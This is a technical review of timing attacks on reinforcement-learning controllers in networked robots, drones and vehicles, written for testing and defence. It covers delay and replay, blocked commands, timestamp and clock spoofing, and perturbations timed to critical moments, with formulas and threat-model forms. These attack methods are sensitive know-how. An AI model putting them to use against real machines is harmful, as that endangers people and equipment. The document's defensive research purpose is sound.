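# Timing attacks on learned controllers in networked robots and cyber-physical systems: testing and defence

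## How timing enters a learned control loop

A cyber-physical system is a machine whose physical behaviour depends on computers and communication links, such as a robot arm, a drone, a water network or a power converter. Sensors measure the machine, a controller turns the measurements into a command, and actuators such as motors and valves carry it out. One pass through this loop is a control tick, and the loop runs many times a second. A learned controller chooses commands using a rule (the policy) that comes from machine learning, usually reinforcement learning. In a networked system, the sensors, controller and actuators exchange data over cables or radio.

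A timing attack interferes with when the steps of the control loop happen. The attacker may hold measurements back, block a radio channel in bursts, slow the processor that runs the policy, or wait for the control step at which a small disturbance does the most harm. Several of these attacks can make the machine go out of control even when all the data that reaches the controller is genuine. Ordinary control theory explains how, and the explanation is the same whether an attacker or a busy Wi-Fi network causes the delay.

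### One tick, from sensor to actuator

Delay is the time between when a measurement or command is produced and when it is used. *PhyAI* (2026), which describes software for running robot policies, treats delay as the sum of five parts: observing, transferring data, waiting in queues, computing the action (inference) and passing it to the actuators.

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Real-Time VLAs*, measured several of these parts on a real robot. Their policy was a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that maps camera images and a written instruction to movements. They moved the robot's joints in small sine waves, filmed the motion beside a screen displaying a time code, and compared the phases of commands, reported joint angles and filmed positions. The camera's time stamp lagged the actual image by 17.7 ms, and the image took another 32.8 ms to reach the computer.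 Inference took 61.6 ms, and the arm needed 15.3 ms to follow a command. These delays add up to about 127 ms between a scene and the resulting motion, excluding any time for transport or queues. Joint angles reached the computer after only 26.4 ms, so even with no fault or attack, the policy combined them with an image about 50 ms old, which is an example of temporal misalignment.

Each component's share of the delay differs from robot to robot. In *Catch Me If You Can* (2026), the whole feedback path took 71 ms, including 62 ms for the camera and less than 2 ms for inference. The same path took about 2 ms in simulation because a simulator has no physical camera or motor. A timing test run only in simulation can therefore miss nearly all of the real delay.

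On a wireless network, packet loss can cause delay. A radio sender waits for a free channel before it transmits, and if the packet is lost, it may have to do both again, as the survey *Wireless Network Design for Control Systems* (2017) explains. If the sender gives up, the message never arrives. Delays can also be correlated over time. In *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays*, Wikman, Proutiere and Broman (2025) recorded 100,000 delays on Wi-Fi at a university library and another series at an office, and found that consecutive delays tended to be similar. A test that draws every delay independently will therefore produce too few long runs of slow ticks.

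Unequal delays can reorder messages. If the message from tick 5 takes three ticks to arrive and the message from tick 6 takes one, the newer message arrives first. The receiver then has to reject the older one when it arrives, as the actuator does in the model in *Symbolic Abstractions of Networked Control Systems* (2014). *A packet-based dual-rate PID control strategy* (2017) instead prevents reordering by making the interval between measurements longer than the longest round trip. This works as long as the designer is right about the longest round trip, but an attacker who can add delay can make that assumption false.

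Jitter is variation in when a periodic step runs, and it arises mostly where steps share a resource. On Wu and colleagues' robot, inference time varied by about 6 ms around its mean without any attack.

*Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) states that only the total delay in the loop matters for choosing actions, not where it occurs. The wireless survey rates delay between controller and actuator as the more critical kind, but the two positions are compatible. When the delay is constant and known, the total is enough. When it varies, the controller can use a time stamp to tell how old a measurement is, but, as Wikman and colleagues point out, it cannot know in advance how long a command will take to reach the actuator.

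### Reinforcement learning and the Markov assumption

Reinforcement learning fits a policy by trial and error. At each tick the policy receives the state s of the machine (for a balanced pole, its angle and speed, among other things) and chooses an action a; the environment returns a new state and a reward r, a number that scores the outcome. Training looks for the policy with the largest expected sum of future rewards. The value function V(s) is that expected sum from state s onward. The function Q(s, a) is the same sum when the controller takes action a now and follows the policy afterwards:

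Q(s, a) = E[ r(k) + γ·r(k+1) + γ²·r(k+2) + … ],

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Given Q, the best action is the one with the highest value. (Training also needs each reward to arrive in time to be matched with the action that earned it, which opens a separate route of attack.)

All of this relies on the Markov assumption that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. If the assumption holds, a controller that observes the current state needs only that observation to choose an action.

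Delay breaks the Markov assumption in two ways, which *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (Alves Neto, 2026) expresses as formulas. With an observation delay of τ ticks, the policy receives s(k−τ) instead of s(k). With an action delay of τ ticks, the next state depends on a(k−τ), an earlier command that the observation does not include. Two situations can then produce the same observation but require different actions, depending on which commands have yet to take effect. In an example from *Networked Control of Nonlinear Systems under Partial Observation Using Continuous Deep Q-Learning* (Ikemoto and Ushio, 2019), measurements take up to two ticks and commands up to three, so a command based on the state at tick k may act on the state at tick k+5. Estimating that later state requires the five previous commands as well as the measurement. Adding a history of recent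 commands to the policy's input is one way to restore the Markov property.

The standard simulated walking robots move deterministically, so a controller that stores its past commands could in theory calculate the robot's current state from an earlier one and lose no performance to delay. Wikman and colleagues added 5% noise to the actions in their experiments so that delay would reduce performance. Testing without noise makes this kind of controller look more tolerant of delay than it is.

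### A worked example

Let x be the distance of some quantity from its set point, say a water level in centimetres. Each tick the command u adds to it: x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k). The controller removes a fraction K of the error it sees, and it sees the error d ticks late, so u(k) = −K·x(k−d) and

x(k+1) = x(k) − K·x(k−d).

K is the gain. Nothing in this example is learned, but a smooth policy behaves approximately like a gain near its set point, and the arithmetic is short.

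Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of $x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0$*, states the exact condition for x to return to zero, and credits it to Kuruklis and to Levin and May (1976), in *A note on difference-delay equations*, which appeared in a journal of population biology:

0 < K < 2·cos( dπ / (2d+1) ).

The limit on the gain K is 2 with no delay, 1 with one tick of delay, about 0.618 with two and about 0.445 with three. For one tick (d = 1), substituting x(k) = λᵏ gives λ² − λ + K = 0. When K is above 1/4, the roots are a complex pair of size √K, so the swings shrink if K is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. In *PipeMare*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found the same recursion in training neural networks with outdated gradients. For long delays, their version of the limit is about π/(2d+1), so doubling the delay roughly halves the permitted gain.

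Now set K = 0.8 and suppose that x has stood at 1 for some time before tick 0.

| Tick k | x(k), no delay | x(k), one tick of delay | x(k), two ticks of delay | Measurement in use with two ticks of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.04 | −0.60 | −0.60 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.01 | −0.76 | −1.40 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.00 | −0.28 | −1.56 | −0.60 |
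| 5 | 0.00 | 0.33 | −1.08 | −1.40 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.04 | −1.56 |
| 7 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 1.29 | −1.08 |
| 8 | 0.00 | −0.15 | 2.15 | 0.04 |

With one tick of delay, the level overshoots, swings and settles. With two ticks, the swings keep growing, and the next trough, at tick 13, is −3.20. By tick 1 the error has dropped to 0.20, but the controller is still using the measurement of 1.00, so it removes another 0.80 at tick 1 and again at tick 2. Every measurement in the last column is true, so a check for falsified values would find nothing. If the loop already has one tick of delay in normal service, an attacker needs to add only one more to cause these growing swings.

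With a gain of 0.5, the loop would stay stable under two ticks of delay, but it would remove only half the error per tick when the network is healthy.

### Lyapunov functions

A simulation that settles proves little about other runs. A Lyapunov function can provide a proof that covers them. Its value depends on the system's state, is zero at the set point and positive elsewhere, and falls as the system returns to the set point. Without delay, V = x² works. Each tick multiplies x by 1 − K, so with K = 0.8 it multiplies V by (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04.

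With one tick of delay x² no longer works. Between ticks 1 and 2 it rises from 0.04 to 0.36, although the loop is stable. The state now has to include the previous value of x, because the next step depends on it, and a suitable function is

V = x(k)² − x(k)·x(k−1) + 0.8·x(k−1)².

Substituting the recursion gives V(k+1) = 0.8·V(k), so the values in the table are 0.80, 0.64, 0.512 and so on. With a two-tick delay and the same gain, no such function exists, because it would prove that the system returns to zero, which it does not.

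The same V can be used to show that this loop stays stable when the delay switches between zero and one tick, even if an attacker picks the pattern. On a tick without delay, V becomes 0.64·x(k)², which is at most 0.94 of its previous value, so V falls with or without the delay. Proving stability under each constant delay separately would not have shown this. The wireless survey warns that variation in delay can cause instability even when the average delay is small.

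### When no command arrives

An actuator needs a rule for ticks when no new command arrives. A common rule is hold-last, which repeats the last command received. Control engineers call this a zero-order hold, and *CALF* (Purves and Liò, 2026) lists it among the standard ways to handle dropped packets.

In the example with K = 0.8 and no delay, the first command of −0.8 takes x from 1 to 0.2. If the next two commands are lost, the actuator repeats −0.8 twice and x goes to −0.6 and then −1.4. These values match the two-tick column because hold-last turns loss into delay, with each lost command making the measurement behind the repeated command one tick older. The level still settles if every second command is lost, since each pair of ticks multiplies x by −0.6, but it diverges if two of every three are lost, since each group of three ticks multiplies x by −1.4.

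The effect of a burst of losses depends on when it starts as well as how long it lasts. If x is near zero when the burst starts, the actuator repeats a command near zero and almost nothing happens, but just after a large correction it repeats that correction. Falling back to a zero command would work better here because this level stays where it is when left alone, though a motor holding up a load would drop it if its command went to zero.

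### Learned policies under delay

Purves and Liò trained policies for CartPole, a standard task in which a cart must keep a pole upright, in an ordinary simulator without delay, where the policies scored 495 out of a possible 500. They then ran the simulated cart on a small computer and the policy on a desktop machine, connected by a real network. Over a cable with about 2 ms of delay and no loss, the same policies scored only 288. Over normal Wi-Fi (30 ms mean delay, 10 ms of jitter, 2% loss) the mean score was 173, and with extra delay, jitter and loss injected (80 ms, 40 ms and 10%) it was 92. Network delay alone can hardly explain the drop to 288, so something else in the move to two machines must have contributed, and it probably lowered the Wi-Fi scores too.

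*Homeward* (2026) isolates the effect of data age more cleanly. It tested simulated robot manipulation at 20 ticks a second and gave the policies images and joint states that were five ticks (0.25 s) old. Among policies not trained for this delay, success rates fell by 15 to 48 percentage points. *Homeward* attributes the drop to movements planned from positions the robot has already left, which repeat motion it has already made. This is another form of the water level's overshoot. In the main experiments, the simulator waited for the policy before advancing the physics, so slow computation added no delay.

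*Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a physical robot running at 10 ticks a second moved smoothly with about 40 ms of total delay, although training had included no delay. When inference time was raised from about 5 ms to 60 ms, the motion became jerky and performance got substantially worse. If the other delays stayed the same, this brought the total to about 95 ms, close to one full tick of 100 ms.

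These delays came from hardware or from researchers who fixed them in advance. An attacker who chooses when to add delay may do more damage with less of it. The tester has to find which timing disturbances make the controller fail, reduce their effect, and show that the reduction is real. For the water level, the tester can do most of this with a formula. Purves and Liò note that neural network policies have no guarantees comparable to those for linear controllers. Much of the evidence therefore has to come from experiments, which need the loop's ordinary timing as a baseline. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that papers on network control report the decision period, the delay of incoming measurements, the delay of outgoing actions and the inference time. It warns that a policy that is optimal in a simulated one-second loop can fail in a loop with five seconds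 of delay. A tester can use those four figures to work out how many ticks of delay the controller already has before an attack.

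## Writing down what the attacker can do to time

How much delay a controller survives depends on who chooses the delay and how much of it they may add. A tester has to settle both before the test starts, and security researchers do this with a threat model, a written description of the attacker. Huang, Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience*, describe an attacker by objective, available actions, limits on those actions, and information. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar division into objective, knowledge and capabilities. Timing attacks need a few more distinctions, and a form with six entries covers them:

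1. Signal: the data that the attacker interferes with. This can be an observation, a command, a reward, a message between robots or a clock.
2. Operation: what the attacker does to the signal. The options are to disturb its value at chosen ticks, delay it, replay an old copy, change the order of messages, withhold it, or slow down the computation that produces it.
3. Knowledge: what the attacker can see when choosing the moment. A white-box attacker knows the policy's parameters, and a black-box attacker sees only some of its inputs and outputs.
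4. Budget: how many ticks, how much time or how much energy the attacker may spend, and over what period.
5. Goal: the event that counts as a success, such as a crash, and whether the attack takes place during training, testing or normal use.
6. Stealth: the checks that the attack has to get past, or "none".

Huang and colleagues discuss attacks on rewards, observations and commands. Clocks belong on the list too, because a wrong clock can mislead a controller even when those three signals are intact. Huang and colleagues also warn that an attack during testing can give a false picture of the policy's performance, so the test equipment needs protection too.

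### The operations as formulas

Let t count control ticks. A strategically timed attack disturbs only selected ticks:

s'(t) = s(t) + b(t)·δ(t), where b(t) is 0 or 1 and b(0) + b(1) + … + b(T) ≤ B.

Here s(t) is the true state, s'(t) is what the policy receives, δ(t) is the disturbance (usually capped in size), T is the last tick and B is the attack budget. This attack falsifies values, but it counts as a timing attack because the attacker chooses when b(t) is 1. If B is large enough to cover every tick, the attacker no longer needs to choose.

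Other attacks leave the values alone. Xiong and Chang (2026), in *STA*, attack simulated driving policies by replacing one sensor's current observation with its reading from n ticks earlier:

o'(t) = o(t−n) if the attacker acts at tick t, and o'(t) = o(t) otherwise.

With each replacement, the policy receives a stale observation, which is a genuine past measurement that it treats as current. Each replacement uses one unit of the attacker's budget, and the attacker can do nothing more once the budget reaches zero.

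This formula can describe either delay or replay, which require different abilities from the attacker. If the receiver always keeps the newest message it has, an attacker who only holds messages back can make the data just one tick older with each tick that passes, so reaching an age of five takes five ticks. Replacing o(t) with o(t−5) straight after a fresh reading is possible only if the attacker can insert an old message and the receiver accepts it as new. A tester who applies the formula at isolated ticks has therefore assumed replay and should record that on the form. Reordering also works only if the receiver fails to reject older messages.

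For a blocked command, let j(t) be 1 on the ticks when the attacker blocks the channel. If the actuator uses hold-last, the command it applies is

u'(t) = u(t) if j(t) = 0, and u'(t) = u'(t−1) if j(t) = 1.

Using a different fallback rule, such as a zero command, changes only the second case. In a pulsed attack, j(t) is 1 in bursts, with normal operation between them.

A latency attack slows the controller's computation. If the policy π needs c ticks to produce a command, the actuator receives u(t) = π(o(t−c)), and the attacker tries to raise c. A delayed reward has the same form as a delayed observation, r'(t) = r(t−n), but harms the controller during learning. For a message between robots, o(t) is what the neighbouring robot reports, such as its position.

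### Accepted timestamps on old data

A receiver normally judges a message's age by the timestamp the sender attaches. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this reported time from the true acquisition time, when the sensor took the measurement. The paper covers cars that combine camera images with scans from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The two sensors run at different rates, so software has to decide which image belongs with which scan.

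Write a₁ and a₂ for the true acquisition times of an image and a scan, and h₁ and h₂ for their timestamps. The software accepts the pair if the timestamps differ by no more than a tolerance τ:

|h₁ − h₂| ≤ τ.

The physical gap between the two measurements is |a₁ − a₂|, which the software never sees. It follows that

|a₁ − a₂| ≤ τ + |h₁ − a₁| + |h₂ − a₂|,

so a small tolerance guarantees a small gap only if both timestamps are accurate. In an example from Shahriar and colleagues, the attacker changes the timestamp on a lidar scan from 163 ms to 183 ms and leaves the scan itself alone. The software then pairs it with a later camera image. The reported gap is within the tolerance, but the two sensors show the road at different moments.

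Old data can carry an acceptable timestamp for several reasons. An attacker who controls the sensor's computer can attach a false time to real data. An attacker who can impersonate the sensor on the robot's internal network can send an old scan with a new timestamp. If the receiver's clock is 100 ms behind, a message that is 100 ms old appears to have just been sent. The error can also occur without an attack, as with the late camera timestamps on Wu and colleagues' robot.

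A digital signature can prove which device produced a message and that nobody has changed it since, but it cannot prove that the timestamp is correct, because a compromised sensor computer can sign a false one.

Comparing sensors with each other can also miss an attack. If the attacker delays the camera and the lidar by the same amount, the time gap between them stays at zero while the controller acts on an old view of the road. Shahriar and colleagues therefore also define the age of each measurement when the sensor data are combined. A tester should record both the gap and the age, and take true acquisition times from a clock that the attacker in the test cannot change.

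### Attacks on the clock

*Control Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems to Satisfy Metric Interval Temporal Logic Objectives* (Niu, Ramasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) models a clock attack as a wrong timestamp on a correct measurement. The controller receives the state x(k), measured at tick k, with the time k + κ, where κ is an integer no smaller than −k, so the reported time is never negative. The attacker knows the state, the correct time and the controller's policy, while the controller observes only the state and the reported time.

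This matters most for tasks with deadlines. Metric interval temporal logic is a formal language for specifying such tasks, for example visiting a certain state every two time units. Niu and colleagues test their method on a simulated control centre that sets the traffic signals at four intersections. The attacker can change the timestamps on vehicle counts. Suppose the centre has to clear a queue by tick 8. If the count from tick 6 arrives labelled tick 3, the centre calculates that it has five ticks left when it has two.

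If the reported times run backwards, as in 0, 1, 0.5, the controller can conclude that someone has changed them. In Niu and colleagues' design, it then stops using the reported time, though they leave the detection method to others. This check considerably restricts an attacker who wants to stay hidden. If a measurement arrives on every tick and the reported times are whole numbers that always rise, they can never fall behind the true time, so the attacker can only make the clock run fast. If a measurement arrives only every second tick, the attacker can also make the clock run slow. Reporting the true ticks 0, 2, 4 and 6 as 0, 1, 2 and 3 passes the check and produces the wrong label in the traffic example.

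Nasrullah and Anwar (2025), in *SoK*, a systematic review of the security of digital clocks, divide clock attacks into three types, and each corresponds to a pattern in κ:

- In time travel, the clock jumps forwards or backwards, so κ changes suddenly.
- In time warping, the clock runs fast or slow and κ keeps growing in one direction. A clock that runs 1% slow is 0.1 s behind after 10 s.
- In increased uncertainty, the clock keeps roughly the right rate over the long run but individual readings become less precise, so κ varies from one reading to the next.

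A controller can be vulnerable to these attacks even if it has no deadline. Suppose a drone estimates its speed from two positions 10 cm apart. If 100 ms passed between them but their timestamps are 125 ms apart, the controller calculates 0.8 m/s instead of the true 1 m/s, even though both positions are correct. A policy that takes speed as an input then receives a false state.

Nasrullah and Anwar find weak points in three layers of a clock:

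- The hardware layer contains the oscillator, often a quartz crystal, and the counters that count its cycles. The crystal's frequency depends on temperature, so someone with physical access can change its rate. Features that vary a processor's frequency to save energy can also distort the time if the software still assumes the old frequency.
- In the software layer, the operating system converts cycles into ordinary time. A program with enough privileges can change the result. One of their hypothetical cases is a car in which malicious software gives each sensor a clock that runs at a different pace, which turns a clock attack into temporal misalignment.
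- The network layer corrects the local clock by exchanging messages with a time server, and an attacker on the route can delay those messages.

Encryption and authentication do not prevent delay attacks in the network layer. Network Time Protocol, the usual way of setting clocks over the internet, measures the round trip to the server and assumes that each direction takes half of it. If each direction normally takes 10 ms and an attacker delays the server's authentic, unaltered reply by another 40 ms, the round trip takes 60 ms. The client then allows 30 ms for a reply that took 50 ms, and sets its clock 20 ms slow. GPS signals travel in one direction only, so there is no round trip to measure. Nasrullah and Anwar cite a proof that one-way time transfer is inherently open to delay attacks.

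In the threat-model form, the tester should therefore state whose clock the attacker can change, which pattern κ follows and how large κ may become. Changing one sensor's clock misaligns that sensor with the others, while changing a clock that all the sensors share keeps them aligned but distorts speeds and deadlines.

### What happened on physical robots

*Experimental Analysis of Denial-of-Service Attacks on Teleoperated Robotic Systems* (Bonaci, Yan and colleagues, 2015) reports tests of communication attacks on the Raven II, a research robot for surgery that a person controls over a network. Six students practised with the robot, then used it to move small plastic cylinders from wells onto pegs. Each student completed 12 trials, covering two peg widths, two distances and three attack levels (none, intermediate and severe). In the attack trials, another computer on the network sent large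 numbers of forged packets to both the robot and the control console. The experimenters chose the intermediate level as the weakest attack with a noticeable effect, and the severe level as the strongest that left the robot usable and did not trigger its emergency stop.

| Pegs and distance | No attack (mean time, s) | Intermediate (s) | Severe (s) | Increase, none to severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
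| Thin, close | 5.3 | 6.4 | 6.9 | 32% |
| Thin, farther | 5.0 | 7.4 | 7.7 | 55% |
| Thick, close | 4.5 | 5.9 | 6.1 | 35% |
| Thick, farther | 4.4 | 6.1 | 7.3 | 65% |

The mean time rose with attack severity in all four arrangements, but Bonaci and colleagues emphasise a much larger effect on the index of performance, which they obtained by fitting Fitts' law. The law predicts the time of a pointing movement as T = a + b·ID, where ID = log₂(1 + D/W) is the difficulty of moving a distance D to a target of width W. The index of performance, 1/b, fell from 9.21 bits per second without an attack to 8.57 at the intermediate level and 0.90 at the severe level, a drop of about 90%.

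That drop exaggerates the practical effect. The constant a also fell, from 3.74 to 2.75 s, so the fitted time for a movement with a difficulty of 3 bits rises only from 4.1 to 6.1 s. The index also depends on difficulty values that the paper reports inconsistently. One table gives the thin pegs the lower difficulty, another gives them the higher, and the fit appears to use the second table's values. With the first table's values, the mean times without an attack tend to fall as the task gets harder, which would make the index meaningless. The fit also excluded times more than half a standard deviation above the mean, but only those more than a full standard deviation below it, so the threshold for excluding slow runs was lower. The means in the table include every run and are the safer evidence.

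Practice also affected the results, as the mean time without an attack fell from 5.3 to 4.4 s over the session. The order of trials was meant to cancel out learning, but every operator followed the same order, so some of the difference between conditions may still come from practice. Bonaci and colleagues conclude that human operators can adapt to a bad connection. A learned controller with fixed parameters does not improve with practice, so a test with human operators may underestimate the harm to such a controller.

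More recent hardware tests also found effects on movement and communication. In *Practical Zero-Trust for Mission-Critical Robotic Fleets* (2026), a flood of network traffic made a mobile robot steer late, take elongated turns and move far from its planned path. In *Federated Cybersecurity Testbed as a Service (FCTaaS)* (2026), an attack on a water-system testbed cut off communication when it sent at least 5 megabits of traffic per second, but failed or only partly worked at lower rates. The sign of success was an alert that the supervisory software had lost its connection, so the test gives little information about what happened to the water.

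Shahriar and colleagues ran their timestamp attack on a testbed with automotive Ethernet, the type of network used inside cars, but studied its effect on driving in a simulator. Xiong and Chang also attacked their learned driving policies in simulation. The hardware results therefore show that network attacks can disrupt real machines, but they cannot be used to estimate how often a learned controller would fail.

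### The form for a wireless drone

Consider a small drone that flies between waypoints indoors. A policy on a ground computer runs at 50 ticks a second. The drone sends its position, speed and tilt by radio and receives thrust and tilt commands, which an onboard stabiliser carries out. With illustrative numbers, the completed form could look like this:

| Entry | Wireless drone |
|---|---|
| Signal | Commands from the ground computer to the drone |
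| Operation | Withhold commands; the drone uses hold-last |
| Knowledge | Black-box: the attacker sees when packets are sent and can watch the drone's position to within about 10 cm, but does not know the policy |
| Budget | At most 10 blocked ticks (0.2 s) in any 100 ticks (2 s) |
| Goal | Push the drone more than 1 m off its planned path during normal use |
| Stealth | Keep total packet loss below 15% in every 10 s, the level that triggers an alarm |

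The entries have to be consistent with each other. If the radio normally loses 2% of packets, this attack raises the total to about 12% without triggering the alarm. If the alarm went off at 5%, the attacker could not use the whole budget without being detected.

If the drone is tilted by 5° when the blocking starts, the tilt accelerates it sideways at about 0.86 m/s². With the budget in the table, the drone drifts about 2 cm in 0.2 s and gains 0.17 m/s, and the policy then has 1.8 s to correct this. Whether it succeeds depends on the policy, which is what the tester wants to find out. If the tester leaves the budget unlimited, the drone drifts 1 m in about 1.5 s while no command from any policy can reach it, so good and bad policies both fail unless the drone happened to be nearly level when the blocking began.

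Published attacks can come close to this extreme. *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (2026) tested attackers that blocked a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor's communication for about 69% to 99.8% of the time. These results provide little evidence about an attacker who can block communication for 10% of the time.

The budget's unit also affects which attacks it allows. Against a standard controller without learning, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning needed an average of 0.755 s of blocking to cause a crash, while one that blocked at regular intervals needed 1.994 s. But the trained attacker blocked 91% of the time and the regular one 82%. A limit in seconds would therefore favour the trained attacker, while a limit of 85% of the time would exclude its average attack and allow the regular one. For some controllers, the budget can be compared with a formal limit. The survey *Cybersecurity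 of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) cites a proof that a control system can remain stable if the blocked share of time stays below a threshold that depends on the system.

Giving the attacker too much knowledge makes a crash hard to interpret. An attacker who knows the drone's exact state and its policy can wait for the tick at which a blocked command does the most harm. If the drone survives a thorough search for such attacks, this is strong evidence that it is robust, because an attacker who knows less can do no better. Niu and colleagues assume a fully informed attacker because they want a controller with the best guaranteed result against any attack in their model. If the drone crashes, however, the tester does not know whether an attacker with only radio traffic and a rough position could have caused it. When the attacker is given too little knowledge, a crash is easier to interpret,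 but survival is weaker evidence of robustness.

The label "black-box" is too imprecise to settle this. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, a black-box attacker builds a substitute policy that approximates the target's behaviour and practises on it. The paper argues that attackers can typically observe states, actions and rewards in the real world. This is doubtful for rewards, since a robot that has finished learning may not calculate them. Xiong and Chang's attacker does not see the policy's internal workings, but it receives all the sensor data and the action the policy would choose without an attack. A real attacker would need a copy of the policy, or a way to query it, to know that action before deciding whether to replace the observation.

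The tester can attack the drone twice within the same attack budget, once with full knowledge and once with only the information in the form. If the drone crashes in both runs, it has a weakness that the expected attacker can exploit. If it crashes only in the run with full knowledge, the weakness is real, but its importance depends on how likely the attacker is to obtain the missing information.

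## Testing perturbations placed at chosen moments

Attacks with the same budget can be harmless or disastrous depending on which ticks they disturb. A tester who disturbs three ticks out of 100 has 161,700 ways to choose them, before deciding what each disturbance should be. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) therefore splits the problem into when to attack and how to attack, and several later attacks use the same split.

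One example is the video game Pong, in which a policy moves a paddle to return a ball. A small change to the image at tick 84, when the ball was close, made the paddle move down instead of up and miss. A change at tick 25, when the ball was far away, did not affect the score.

Randomly timed disturbances can easily miss the ticks that matter. Suppose an episode has 30 ticks and a disturbance causes a crash on only three of them. A tester who disturbs three ticks at random hits at least one of those three in about 28% of runs, so a single run will usually make this fragile controller look robust. Ten runs with new random choices would have about a 96% chance of finding the weakness, if the critical ticks stay in the same place.

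### Preference and value thresholds

Lin and colleagues' rule uses the gap between the policy's most and least preferred actions. If π(s, a) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, the gap is

c(s) = max π(s, a) − min π(s, a),

and the attacker disturbs the tick when c(s) is at least a threshold β. A large gap suggests that the choice of action matters. Here are two invented distributions for a small vehicle:

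| Situation | Left | Straight | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Obstacle ahead, to the right | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.88 |

With β = 0.5, the attacker skips the first tick and attacks the second. It then looks for a small disturbance that makes the policy rank "right", its least preferred action, first.

Some policies, such as a deep Q-network (DQN), produce Q-values instead of probabilities. A DQN estimates Q(s, a) for every action on a finite list and picks the action with the highest value. Lin and colleagues convert these values to probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where T is a constant called the temperature. For Q-values of 5, 4 and 1, the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities is 0.71 at T = 1 but only 0.13 at T = 10. Dividing all the rewards by ten has the same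 effect as raising T from 1 to 10. A tester therefore has to set the threshold β from the gaps that the policy produces in ordinary runs, and cannot copy it from a published experiment.

In tests on five Atari video games, attacks timed by this rule reduced the score as much as attacking every tick, but used only 25% of ticks on average. The experiment did not test attacking a random 25% of ticks, which might also have lowered the score a lot, so it does not show how much the rule's timing mattered.

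*Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) came closer to a matched comparison. Its attacker disturbed a Pong frame only when the value function V(s) was above 1.4, which tends to happen when the policy is close to scoring. This took about 120 disturbances per episode, while disturbing every tenth frame took about 125 and did much less harm. The evidence comes from one game, but the number of attacks can hardly explain the difference. Kos and Song also tried computing a new disturbance only every tenth frame and reusing it on the frames in between. This worked as well as computing a new one for every frame, so an attacker who can disturb every control tick may need to compute far fewer disturbances than there are ticks.

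In many control tasks, a high state value V is a poor guide to when to perturb. If the reward penalises error, V is highest when the machine is at its set point and low when it is far from it. Suppose a hovering drone has Q-values of −1 for its best action and −3 for its worst, while near a wall they are −20 and −100. A threshold on V would select the hovering drone, where taking the worst action instead of the best lowers the expected return by only 2, compared with 80 near the wall. A tester who has the Q-values can instead rank ticks by the gap between the best and worst actions.

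### Looking ahead to the damage

Both rules judge a tick by the policy's own estimates. The critical-point attack that Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developed predicts what would happen to the machine instead. It has four steps at each tick:

1. Predict the state M ticks ahead if nobody interferes.
2. Predict it again for each possible sequence of N wrong actions, with the policy acting normally afterwards.
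3. Compare the two predictions using a measure of danger chosen for the task.
4. Attack if the difference exceeds a threshold, and otherwise move on to the next tick.

In the car-racing simulator TORCS, the danger measure was the car's distance from the centre of the road. The attack changed one steering command (N = 1) and looked three ticks ahead (M = 3), because the effect of bad steering takes a few ticks to appear. On each tick it compared 200 steering angles. Its predictions of which moments were critical were right 81.5% of the time.

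The critical-point attack needed only one attacked tick to make the car crash or lose control. The preference-gap rule needed about 80 ticks, or 20% of the episode, for the same effect. It tended to attack on straight road, where the policy had a strong preference because it could collect a lot of reward. The critical-point attack tended to act near a corner, where the car was unstable. A strong preference for one action therefore doesn't always mark a critical moment. But the two attacks also differed in the wrong action they tried to induce, so timing may not explain the whole difference. The difference was much smaller in the games Pong and Breakout, where the critical-point attack needed two ticks in each game and the preference-gap rule needed six in Pong and five in Breakout.

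Sun and colleagues had to train a prediction model on about 20 million frames. A tester whose simulator can save and restore its state does not need such a model, because the tester can run each alternative in the simulator. Trying 200 steering angles at each of 400 ticks, with three ticks of lookahead, takes 240,000 simulated ticks. The tester still has to supply the danger measure, and a poor one will make the search pick the wrong moments.

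Sun and colleagues' second method, the antagonist attack, does not use the danger measure. It trains another policy, the antagonist, which sees the state and outputs a number p and a wrong action. If p is above 0.5, the attacker disturbs the observation to induce that action. The antagonist's reward is the negative of the victim's reward, and a cap limits the number of attacks per episode. In simulated control tasks, an antagonist needed two attacked ticks to bring down an inverted pendulum, one for a hopping robot, three for a two-legged walker and five for a running robot.

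The preference gap is hard to apply to these robots because their actions, such as joint torques, are continuous, so there is no finite list from which to take a least preferred action. *Strategically-Timed State-Observation Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Qiaoben, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) presents the Tentative Frame Attack, designed for this setting. The attack uses a fixed method to make disturbances, and only the choice of ticks is trained. The paper reports more damage than from attacking every tick. This is possible because a fixed method can produce some disturbances that do no harm or even help the victim, and a good timing rule leaves those out. An attacker with full control over the size of each disturbance would gain nothing from being limited to fewer ticks, since it could always choose a disturbance of zero.

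*Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2019) describes rules based on the undisturbed policy or its Q-values as first-order approximations of an optimal attack. Q(s, a) is calculated as if the policy will behave normally after the current action, so it doesn't account for an attacker who plans to strike again. The rules can therefore miss two disturbances that are harmless separately but cause a failure together.

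### Pulsed sensor zeroing and a comparison of timing rules

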